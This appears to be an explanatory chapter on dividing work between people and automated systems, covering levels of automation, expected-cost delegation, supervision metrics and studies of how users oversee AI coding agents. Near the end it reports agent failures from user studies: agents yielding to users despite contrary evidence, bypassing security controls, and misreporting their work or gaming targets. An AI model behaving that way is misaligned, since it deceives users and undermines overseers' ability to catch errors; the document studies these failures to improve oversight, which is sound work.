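A machine and a person can divide work in many ways besides having the machine advise the clerk on every request or decide most requests alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the best-known scale of these arrangements in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. They doubted that fully autonomous robots could be built soon, and recommended adding modest computer help while people kept the higher-level planning and decisions.

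### Ten levels of automation

In its usual form, the scale runs as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
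| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the person does nothing. If the refund clerk falls behind, customers wait at level 5, but at level 6 the money goes out unchecked. A clerk with 1,000 requests a day and 29 seconds for each would have too little time to use the veto effectively. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the agent tells the person afterwards. Customers would get the same answers at all three, but the firm would find it harder to learn about the agent's errors as the level rose.

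The scale describes a single decision, but most jobs involve several steps. An agent that collects every document and leaves the judgement to the clerk does much of the work, yet it would rank near the bottom of the scale. Shneiderman (2020) reports in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that Sheridan later said people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

The engineering body SAE uses a similar scale for cars, from level 0 (the driver does everything) to level 5 (the car can drive wherever a person could). At level 3 the driver hands over safety-critical functions under certain conditions, and at level 4 the car performs all of them, but only in certain areas and weather. Waymo's driverless service fits level 4. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the scale leaves out emergency braking and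 lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in driving.

### Four stages of work

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a job into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. The refund firm could use this idea to set different levels for simple returns, which the agent gets right 95% of the time, and disputed charges, which it gets right 70% of the time.

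| Stage | In refund work | Simple returns | Disputed charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collecting the complaint, photographs and order history | Agent | Agent |
| Information analysis | Working out what probably happened | Agent | Agent drafts, clerk checks |
| Decision and action selection | Choosing a refund, replacement or refusal | Agent | Clerk |
| Action implementation | Paying and writing to the customer | Agent | Agent, after the clerk decides |

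No single level describes the right-hand column. The agent does nearly all of the collecting and paying, and none of the deciding.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effects on the operator. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* lists four: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The table's design reduces the clerk's workload from about 83 hours a day to about 17, because the clerk handles 200 disputes instead of all 1,000 requests. It also preserves the clerk's skill at disputes. But the clerk no longer sees returns, so would be slow to notice that a new kettle keeps breaking. The clerk would also be out of practice if the agent's service went down and 800 returns had to be processed by hand. Complacency is a risk wherever the agent drafts the analysis, because the clerk may accept the draft without opening the file.

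Designers only then consider secondary criteria, such as the automation's reliability and the harm its decisions can cause. If the agent's 70% score on disputes would lead to expensive mistakes, the firm has a reason to keep that decision with the clerk, even if the clerk would gladly give it up.

Parasuraman and colleagues present their model as an objective basis for choosing what to automate. It gives designers a sensible list of things to check, but they must still judge how much lost skill is acceptable to save an hour of work. Designers can use the model before building a system only if they can predict those four effects.

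### Gains in routine work, losses after a breakdown

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments to test whether the effects were predictable. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level, covered a later stage, or both. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if every increase in automation went with a better result and −1 if every increase went with a worse one. They then averaged the correlations across experiments.

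| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have further to fall. The results for workload and situation awareness are less certain. The effect on workload narrowly missed statistical significance, the effect on situation awareness narrowly reached it, and the results of individual experiments went in both directions.

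"Breaks down" here means that the automation stopped completely and the operators had to do the whole task by hand. For the refund firm, the equivalent is an outage on a busy morning, not the 100 wrong decisions the agent makes on a normal day. When operators followed wrong advice or missed something the automation had missed, the researchers counted it as a loss of situation awareness.

Onnasch and her co-authors found no level of automation low enough to bring benefits without losses, although some earlier researchers had recommended medium levels as a safe compromise. The losses seemed to grow sharply when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this line, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. They suggest that people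 who choose the actions themselves stay aware of what is going on. They advise keeping people involved in decisions wherever taking over by hand matters, which would favour an agent that sorts and summarises refund requests over one that decides them.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. One was the space-capsule experiment, where the evidence of skill loss was weak. The ranking method also records only the order of the results, not the size of the differences, so a slight loss can count as much as a disastrous one.

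One experiment in the meta-analysis also fits the boundary badly. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found lower workload and higher situation awareness when a computer chose among the options, although this is the step where automation is supposed to reduce people's awareness. Performance was only slightly better. It was significantly worse when the person and the computer came up with options together than when either did so alone.

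### Do the levels predict anything at work?

Jamieson and Skraaning have spent years testing automation on complex process-control tasks in realistic simulators, and they find the levels of little use there. They note that 14 of the 18 experiments used only students. In the other four, routine performance was better with more automation in one (airline pilots), worse in one (military personnel doing a task outside their expertise) and no different in two. In their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, more automation improved the operators' situation awareness but made no difference to their routine performance or workload.

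This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the meta-analysis to a power station or an experienced refund clerk. But it leaves the lumberjack effect largely untested rather than refuted. Only one of those five experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and a single null result can't settle the matter. The experiment with airline pilots is Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, which the comparison treats as a clean success for automation. In that study, wrong advice did most harm when the aid recommended a response, which is roughly where the boundary should be.

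Jamieson and Skraaning think the concept is at fault, not a shortage of data. They describe airlines that began with fixed levels of automation for their pilots and later dropped the levels. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off separately, so the combinations don't form a single scale from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody did.

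Jamieson and Skraaning are answering Kaber, who has worked on levels of automation since the 1990s. By their account, he concedes that the predictions are inconsistent but defends the levels as handy and as the best thing researchers can offer designers until something replaces them. He also wants finer-grained versions. They reply that a poor prediction isn't very useful just because it is the only one available, particularly in a safety-critical plant. Wickens (2017), a co-author of both the four-stage model and the meta-analysis, argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the trade-off in some ways and elaborating it in others would meet some of Kaber's concerns.

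A firm doesn't have to wait for them to agree. The stages are a good way to write down exactly who does what, even if they don't predict how well the arrangement will work. To find that out, the firm would have to try the arrangement with its own clerks.

### Interdependence and human control

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich object instead that a level describes how the work is divided, as though the person and the machine could then work independently. In their view, the parts depend on each other, and a designer should work out what the person and the machine each need to observe, predict and direct in the other's work. If the agent collects the evidence for a disputed charge and the clerk decides, the clerk has to know what the agent looked for and failed to find. Two systems that leave the decision to the clerk have the same level at that stage, even if only one of them shows the clerk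 this information.

Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, so more of one doesn't have to mean less of the other. A surgical robot is highly automated and also gives the surgeon finer control than an unaided hand would have. He accepts that some jobs need to be high on one axis and low on the other. Airbags and pacemakers must act too fast for anyone to intervene, while people want to play the piano themselves. He also warns against too much of either. His example of excessive automation is the automatic system behind the 737 MAX crashes, which Boeing didn't describe in the pilots' manual or train pilots to override. His example of excessive human control is a car that starts for a drunk driver.

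Shneiderman's examples show that human control and automation can rise together, but they don't show that this is always possible. The refund clerk could have a great deal of control over a highly automated agent by writing its rules, capping its payments and reversing its mistakes. Controlling each decision, however, takes five minutes of the clerk's attention every time. A better screen might reduce that to two minutes, but 1,000 requests would still take 33 hours. The more decisions the clerk controls individually, the less time automation saves.

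### Levels for AI agents

The scales proposed for AI agents mostly go back to one dimension. Mitchell and colleagues, in their paper against fully autonomous agents, rank systems by how much control the model has over what the program does next. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank them by the role left to the user:

- operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request
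- collaborator: the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together
- consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences
- approver: the agent works alone and asks only for consent, for instance before a risky step
- observer: the user watches and can stop the agent

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from what the agent is capable of. The distinction is useful because developers can keep the user as operator of a very capable agent, or let a poor one run with nobody doing more than watching. ("Operator" has a narrower meaning here than the person who uses or supervises a system.) They suggest that certificates could state the level of autonomy at which an agent may work.

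A certificate of an agent's autonomy level would record the user's role, not how well the user performs it. If the refund agent submits 1,000 payments a day and the clerk approves them without checking, the certificate would still list the clerk as an approver, even though the clerk is effectively an observer. The level also stays the same whether the agent is right 90% of the time or 60%, and whether a mistake costs $8 or $8,000. The firm needs to know the agent's accuracy and the cost of its mistakes to decide which level is appropriate.

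### Comparing expected costs

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) use expected-value decision theory to decide whether a person or a machine should do a job. For each option, they multiply the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The job should go to the option with the lower expected loss.

Assume that a wrong refund decision costs the firm 40 dollars on average and that five minutes of the clerk's time costs 3. Per request, the costs are:

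agent: 0.10 × 40 = 4

clerk: 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 5

The agent is cheaper by a dollar a request, or 1,000 dollars a day, even though it makes twice as many mistakes. The clerk becomes cheaper if an error costs more than 60 dollars, because the clerk's extra accuracy is then worth more than the clerk's time. The clerk is also cheaper if one agent decision in 1,000 causes a further loss of 2,000 dollars and the clerk never makes that mistake, because this raises the agent's cost per request by 2 dollars, to 6 dollars.

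Sheridan and Parasuraman designed their method for detecting failures, where misses and false alarms have different costs. Refunds are similar, since paying an invalid claim is a miss and refusing a valid one is a false alarm. If P is the share of claims that are invalid, and correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of errors is

P × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − P) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

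The 40 dollars could be the average of 70 dollars for a wrong payment and 10 for a wrong refusal, if the two mistakes were equally common. With 200 invalid claims among the 1,000, the agent would then pay 50 of them and refuse 50 of the 800 valid ones, while the clerk would make 25 mistakes of each kind. The totals would still be 4 dollars for the agent and 5 for the clerk. But if people learned that the agent was easy to fool and invalid claims rose above about 32% of the total, the clerk would be cheaper, even if neither had become worse at telling good claims from bad.

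The method can compare modes of automation as well as choose between clerk and agent. At 40 dollars an error, these are the daily costs of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Errors | Cost of errors | Clerk's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk decides alone | 50 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Clerk decides with the agent's advice | 47 | 1,880 | 3,000 | 4,880 |
| Agent decides alone | 100 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
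| Agent hands its 200 doubtful requests to the clerk | 34 | 1,360 | 600 | 1,960 |

Handing the doubtful requests to a person is the cheapest arrangement here, and it is cheaper than letting the agent decide alone whenever an error costs more than about $9. The level of automation would have been a poor guide to this result, because the two arrangements in the middle of that scale are the cheapest and the third cheapest.

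It also helps to apply the rule to each kind of request separately. If the agent gets 5% of returns and 30% of disputes wrong, it costs 2 dollars per return and 12 dollars per dispute, while the clerk costs 5 dollars for either. Giving the returns to the agent and the disputes to the clerk would cost 2,600 dollars a day. The rule can also be applied separately to claims of different sizes. If an error costs 20 dollars on 900 requests and 220 dollars on another 100, the average is still 40 dollars, but the clerk is cheaper for the 100.

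### Reversibility and unknown probabilities

An error costs less if the firm can undo it, and a wrong refusal is easier to undo than a wrong payment. Suppose the firm held every payment for three days and this halved the cost of a wrong payment, from 70 dollars to 35. The agent's expected cost would fall from 4 dollars to 2.25 and the clerk's from 5 to about 4.13. The agent's advantage would nearly double, because it makes more wrong payments than the clerk does. Honest customers would have to wait three days longer, but a firm can often hand over control safely more cheaply by making actions reversible than by making the agent more accurate.

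Expected cost is a poor guide to losses that a firm can't survive. A loss of 2,000 dollars once in 1,000 requests happens about once a day, so it averages out and the firm can budget for it. A mistake that would bankrupt the firm happens only once, and the money saved beforehand doesn't help. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria, including one that decision theorists often use, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. This protects against ruin but doesn't take probability into account, so a firm that followed it would refuse to delegate a task because of a disaster that might happen once in a billion years.

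More often, nobody knows the probabilities. The firm can sometimes still decide by working out the error rate above which the agent is no longer cheaper. If each error costs 40 dollars, that rate is 12.5%. If someone rechecks 20 decisions a day for 20 working days, 400 in all, and finds 10% wrong, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%, so the firm can't quite be sure the agent is cheaper. About 550 rechecked decisions with the same error rate would settle it.

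The same calculation applies to rare losses. If a disaster costs 2,000 dollars, delegation stops being the better choice when disasters happen more than once in 2,000 requests. By the rule of three, 6,000 requests without a disaster would rule out such a rate at the usual 95% level. The firm handles that many requests in six days, though the test only works if it would notice a disaster. For a loss of 2 million dollars, the break-even rate is one in 2 million, and the firm would need more than 16 years of operation without a disaster. The agent's record alone therefore can't justify delegation, and the firm would need to cap what the agent can pay.

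### Autonomy that adapts to performance

Because these numbers change, some researchers propose that the division of work should change with them. In adaptive automation, a system takes on more or less of a task depending on the situation, the operator's condition or the system's measured performance. The refund firm could do this by repeating its cost comparison every month for each kind of request. If the agent's error rate on disputes fell from 30% to below 12.5%, the agent would take over disputes. Until then, it would have to keep deciding them without acting on its decisions, so that the firm could measure its error rate.

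If the firm switches often, it will sometimes be reacting to chance. A month's random sample contains about 80 disputes. If the agent's true error rate on disputes was 10%, chance alone would push the measured rate above 12.5% in roughly one month in six, and the firm would take the work away for no reason. The firm could require a clear margin before it changes anything, but it would then react later when the agent really does get worse.

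Azevedo (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a mathematical version of adaptive autonomy in *Minimal Oversight*. The aim is to use as little oversight as possible while meeting a quality target. The most practical recommendation is to keep two success rates apart: the raw rate, before anyone corrects the agent's work, and the corrected rate, afterwards. If a reviewer checks a share k of decisions and catches a fraction c of the errors in them,

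corrected rate = raw rate + (1 − raw rate) × c × k

If an agent answered customers correctly 90% of the time, and a clerk checked every answer and caught 70% of the errors, customers would get the right answer 97% of the time. A manager who mistook 97% for the agent's own accuracy and stopped the checks would be back at 90%. In simulations by Azevedo, who calls this masking, policies based on accuracy after correction gave agents 36% too much authority.

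The formula also gives the amount of checking needed to reach a target. The clerk would have to check about 71% of the agent's decisions to reach 95%, and could not reach 98% even by checking them all. When a target is out of reach, Azevedo advises against delegating until the firm has a better agent, a better reviewer or a smaller task. Selective handoff requires much less checking, getting 96.6% right with the clerk seeing a fifth of the requests. The formula requires more because it assumes the reviewer can't tell which decisions are likely to be wrong.

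Azevedo's rule for dividing up the work is harder to accept. It makes the amount delegated under review proportional to s × √(s(1 − s)), where s is the raw success rate on that kind of task. The amount is highest when s is 75%. Applied to refunds, the rule would delegate disputes about one and a half times as heavily as returns, although the agent gets disputes wrong six times as often. Azevedo reasons that reviewers find few errors in work that is nearly always right. That is a good reason to review returns less, but a strange reason to delegate fewer of them. A separate cap on the agent's authority, which the proposal allows, could prevent this.

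The proposal also includes an estimate of how long an agent can run before someone has to intervene. The margin is the best quality the arrangement can achieve, minus the target and a penalty for complicated workflows. Dividing the margin by the rate at which quality declines gives the time available. In a partly realistic example of software development, the margin is 0.064 and quality declines by 0.012 per period, which gives about 5.3 periods. If the refund firm could reach 97%, wanted 95% and lost 0.1 percentage points a week, it would have 20 weeks, ignoring the penalty. That is an average, so quality would often fall below the target sooner. The firm would also struggle to measure the decline, because the agent would lose only 0.4 points over four weeks, while a sample of 400 decisions has a margin of error of about 3 points.

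Azevedo acknowledges that the theory has had little testing. The simulations share its assumptions, so they check the mathematics but not whether real agents behave this way, and even in the simulations the formula overestimated the running time by about 20%. The main experiments don't compare the method with strong alternatives. The theory treats every outcome as either right or wrong, so an $8 mistake counts as much as an $8,000 one. It also assumes that agents don't learn what their reviewers overlook, and that a reviewer catches the same fraction of errors no matter how many files there are to read or how rare the errors are. This last assumption conflicts with most research on people who monitor machines.

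## How much supervision does delegated work need, and does it catch errors?

A firm that assigns clerks to supervise agents needs to know how long a clerk can leave an agent alone, how many agents one clerk can supervise, and what share of the agents' errors the clerk will catch. Robotics researchers developed measures for the first two in the early 2000s. The third needs a separate measurement, because a clerk can spend hours supervising an agent and still miss most of its errors.

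### Neglect tolerance and fan-out

Suppose the refund firm also has agents that trace lost parcels, which takes hours of messaging couriers. Each agent works well for about 20 minutes before it gets stuck or follows a false lead, and the clerk then needs 4 minutes to correct it.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, call these two periods neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to its best. Fan-out, the number of such systems that one person can run, is

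fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

By this measure, the clerk can supervise six parcel agents (20/4 + 1). While one agent works for 20 minutes, the clerk has time for five four-minute visits, one to each of the others.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same number from the share of a person's time that each robot demands. A parcel agent takes 4 of every 24 minutes, a sixth of the clerk's time, so six of them would fill the day. Olsen and Goodrich use the term "neglect tolerance" for how long an operator can leave a system before its performance falls below an accepted level. Crandall and colleagues use it for that time and the time the operator spends on the system, taken together.

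Fan-out depends on the quality of work the firm accepts. If the firm wanted better work and the clerk had to return every 12 minutes, fan-out would fall to four. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can lengthen neglect time just by slowing a robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. When researchers measure neglect time by watching people use a robot, the result partly reflects trust, since people who distrust a robot step in sooner.

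These measures suit a machine that drifts off course when nobody attends to it. The refund agent, however, is as accurate in the last hour of the day as in the first. If the firm accepts 85% accuracy, the clerk can neglect the agent until something changes, such as the arrival of a new kettle. If the firm demands 95%, the agent is below the threshold from the start, so its neglect time is zero. Neglect time does not measure how many of the 100 daily errors a supervisor would catch.

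### Why six agents are too many

Crandall and colleagues describe fan-out as an upper bound. One reason is that the operator needs time to work out what a robot has been doing, during which the robot's performance may keep falling. Suppose the clerk spends a minute reading an agent's messages before starting to help. The clerk then has to return after 19 minutes instead of 20, and each visit takes 5 minutes instead of 4. Fan-out falls to 19/5 + 1, or 4.8, so the clerk can manage only four agents.

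Waiting lowers it further. The formula assumes that the agents need help one after another, but several may get stuck at once. Suppose the times between problems and the lengths of visits follow exponential distributions, with averages of 20 and 4 minutes. With six agents, a standard queueing model predicts that a stuck agent waits an average of nearly 6 minutes for the clerk. On average, about four agents are working at any moment, instead of the five that a perfect schedule would allow. With only four agents, the average wait falls to about 2.6 minutes and about three are working, so the fifth and sixth agents together add only about one working agent.

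Olsen and Goodrich describe the same levelling off in teams of robots. They add that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember the state of each one. They also report an experiment by Crandall in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. A more autonomous control scheme let them do significantly more arithmetic and drive marginally better, though the experiment had very few participants. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators supervising robots together, and their simulations suggest that operators may be more effective when they work below full capacity.

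Interaction time is also hard to observe, since much of it is spent thinking. *Fan-out* measures how many robots a person can run and uses that number to calculate the effort each one takes. If the clerk can keep only four parcel agents going, the formula gives an interaction time of 20/3, or 6.7 minutes, even if a visit appears to take only 4 minutes by the clock.

### Taking over within seconds

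The driver of a partly automated car may have only seconds to take control, whereas a parcel agent can wait a few minutes. Takeover time is the interval between a warning or a visible hazard and the driver's first intervention. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times from these studies averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long drivers chose to take rather than how fast they could respond.

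The researchers also compared conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task (few studies) | +1.19 seconds |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Warning by sound instead of only by sight (few studies) | −1.41 seconds |

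If a car rarely needs help, its driver gets little practice at taking over, so most takeovers on the road will be more like a study participant's first than their second.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also stress that individual drivers can take much longer than these averages and that collisions come from the slow end of the distribution. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82). In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a bell curve, about 7% of them would need more than seven seconds, a time limit that researchers often use. Real takeover times have a longer tail than a bell curve, but these drivers had no urgent reason to hurry and might have been faster in an emergency.

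Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed amount of warning before a takeover suits every driver. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. Drivers who get too little warning manoeuvre hastily and poorly, but they may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. The eleven studies they list recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. In eight of these, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the studies give little evidence about how much warning is too much.

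Results from simulators may also be misleading, and only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over in 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. However, watching the road was probably those drivers' job.

The takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected mostly measure how quickly people respond to a request, because the car told the driver to take over in 486 of the 520 conditions. This is a more basic limit on using takeover time to measure supervision, since an agent that wrongly refuses a refund makes no such request. Even a quick response may come before the driver understands the situation. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready changes little between situations, so they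 don't count a takeover until the driver deliberately steers or brakes.

### More supervision or better supervision

The amount of supervision is the attention the operator gives, measured in hours, files opened or decisions approved. Its effect is the number of errors it prevents. The catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, links the amount of supervision to its effect.

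Suppose the refund agent makes 100 errors a day and a reviewer catches 60% of them, leaving 40. The firm then buys a better agent that makes 50 errors a day. Because the reviewer now sees fewer errors, they become less alert and catch only 20%, which still leaves 40. Customers are no better off, even though the agent makes half as many errors and the reviewer may open as many files as before.

The agent's errors have only halved, but corrections in the firm's log would fall from 60 a day to 10, making the agent look six times as reliable. The number of interventions equals errors multiplied by the catch rate, plus any unnecessary interventions.

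The drop to 20% is an assumption, and a real reviewer's catch rate might fall less. At any catch rate above 20%, the new agent would leave fewer errors than the old one. The firm can't know whether this is the case without measuring the catch rate.

### Measuring the catch rate

The outsider who rechecks a random sample of requests can also measure the catch rate by judging the agent's decisions as they were before the reviewer changed any. If the outsider finds 40 errors by the agent and the reviewer had already corrected 24 of them, the catch rate is 60%. At 20 requests a day, finding 40 errors would take about 20 working days, and the estimate would be accurate only to within about 15 percentage points. The estimate would also be too high if the outsider tended to miss the same difficult errors as the reviewer.

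Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the review queue. This measures the catch rate more precisely and with less rechecking. With five planted errors a day, the firm would have 100 after 20 working days, enough to measure a catch rate of 60% to within about 10 percentage points.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the firm plants only wrong prices, it learns nothing about how well the reviewer spots a staged photograph of a broken kettle. Planting errors can also change the reviewer's performance, which it is meant to measure. Five planted errors a day make little difference to a reviewer who already faces 100. But if the agent made only one error a day, five planted ones would make errors six times as common, and the reviewer would probably be more alert than usual.

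A reviewer can also add errors by overturning correct decisions. If the reviewer who catches 60 errors also reverses 1% of the agent's 900 correct decisions, 49 customers a day get the wrong answer instead of 40. The outside sample would reveal these mistakes, but planted errors would not.

The experiments on decision aids measured something close to a catch rate. In the first space-capsule experiment, for example, 57% of aided students rejected the wrong diagnosis. Evidence about AI agents is less direct. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites a study by Virk and Liu in which people who weren't programmers often missed critical flaws in an AI's analysis of code, even after a warning that the AI makes mistakes. Warning people is evidently not enough, but a firm can't estimate how many errors will get through from a word like "often".

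### How people supervise coding agents

Companies that sell agents have far more data than any laboratory on how much supervision agents receive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code, and with agents that other companies build on its models. For Claude Code, it measured how long the agent works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

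Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds that changed little over several months. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the duration that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It has since declined somewhat, which Anthropic attributes partly to new users and the end of the holidays. The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so it probably reflects changes in what people ask the agent to do and how far they trust it, as well as better models.

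Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users.

Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This resembles the refund firm's selective handoff, but these figures don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary.

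Among agents built by other companies, people were involved in 87% of tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file) on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. Anthropic suggests that the figure may be lower for complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

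### Do experienced users still monitor?

Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise agents, but shift from approving each action to watching what the agent does and stepping in when necessary. It thinks the rise in interruptions indicates "some form of active monitoring".

This is plausible, since people who had stopped watching would be unlikely to interrupt more often. But the rise in interruptions has other possible causes. A new user can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval, while someone who has turned approvals off can only interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may be objections that would otherwise have been refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

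Experienced users may also have supervised agents differently from the start. The analysis of experience covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. Following the same users over time would separate the effect of experience from differences between users who stay and users who leave.

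Many interruptions happen for reasons other than catching errors. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The catch rate could have fallen even if every interruption stopped an error. Suppose the agent makes an error in 10% of new users' turns and in 20% of experienced users' turns, because experienced users give it harder work. New users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would then catch 50% of errors, and experienced users, who interrupt 9%, would catch 45%. Experienced users would miss errors in 11% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

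The same problem affects Anthropic's evidence from its own staff. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff could have intervened less because Claude Code worked better or because they paid less attention. The higher success rate favours the first explanation, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it might miss the same errors as the staff.

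The study has several limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. The data come from one provider over a few months, and Anthropic's own model classified them because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations. For other companies' agents, the researchers could see only individual actions, so a person may have reviewed the work later without their knowing. Claude Code's users mostly write software, which they can test by running it. Anthropic expects the shift away from approving each action to be slower or different in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, which is true of refund decisions.

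Anthropic recommends that regulators not require a person to approve every action, since this may add friction without making anyone safer. Many people do turn such approvals off when they can, but the evidence doesn't show that the monitoring that replaces them catches as many errors.

### What users notice

How closely people want to supervise an agent also depends on the task. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students give five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. When it emailed a professor, the students trusted it least (3.10 on a scale from 1 to 5) and most wanted it to ask first (4.65). They were less concerned when it chose which version of an assignment to submit, although the researchers had classed that task as higher-stakes.

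The email was the only task in which the agent's work went straight to someone else, so the result fits the idea that people guard most closely against visible actions they can't undo. With only five tasks, however, something else about the email could explain the result. The same pattern might appear at the refund firm if its clerk read every letter to a customer carefully but only glanced at the payments.

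Mittal and colleagues' study of agent failures gives another reason to doubt users' reports. The 73 experienced users in the study had more often encountered the types of failure that participants considered easy to notice (a rank correlation of 0.46). For example, 15 of 17 had encountered agents that gave in to a user despite contrary evidence, but only 5 of 17 had encountered one that bypassed a security control. This may be because agents seldom bypass security controls or because users seldom find out when they do.

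Users who had encountered a type of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than users who only thought it plausible. This may be because experience teaches people what to look for. But people can only report failures they noticed, so the same difference would appear even if experience taught them nothing.

Some failures happen because the user is away. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed, the most common complaint, making up 15% of all accounts, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Of the 17 participants who rated this failure, 11 had experienced it. It belongs to a wider group of complaints about wasted resources and badly timed stopping, whose share grew between January 2025 and June 2026. The share about agents ignoring instructions or departing from plans fell from 31% to 21%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that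 agents have got better at following instructions and that users have responded by giving them longer jobs. For the parcel agents, a time limit would prevent most of this waste without anyone having to watch them.

Checking everything can take more time than delegating saves. One Reddit user who supervised most of an agent's actions reported that the work took several times longer than doing it by hand. Among study participants who described how they would change their habits after a failure, the most common answer was to give the agent better instructions (36%). They turned to manual checks mainly after an agent had misreported its work or met a target without achieving its purpose. This makes sense because better instructions are little help if the agent's report is wrong. Mittal and colleagues recommend that software show users independent evidence of what an agent did, such as screenshots,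 and organize it by goal instead of as one long log.

A second model can also reduce the burden of supervision by reviewing risky actions. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe such a reviewer at Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Most actions don't need review, because fixed rules already allow them or they run in an isolated environment. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and explains why, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of conversations include an interruption to the user. Previously, roughly 40% of actions were blocked for some of Cursor's business customers.

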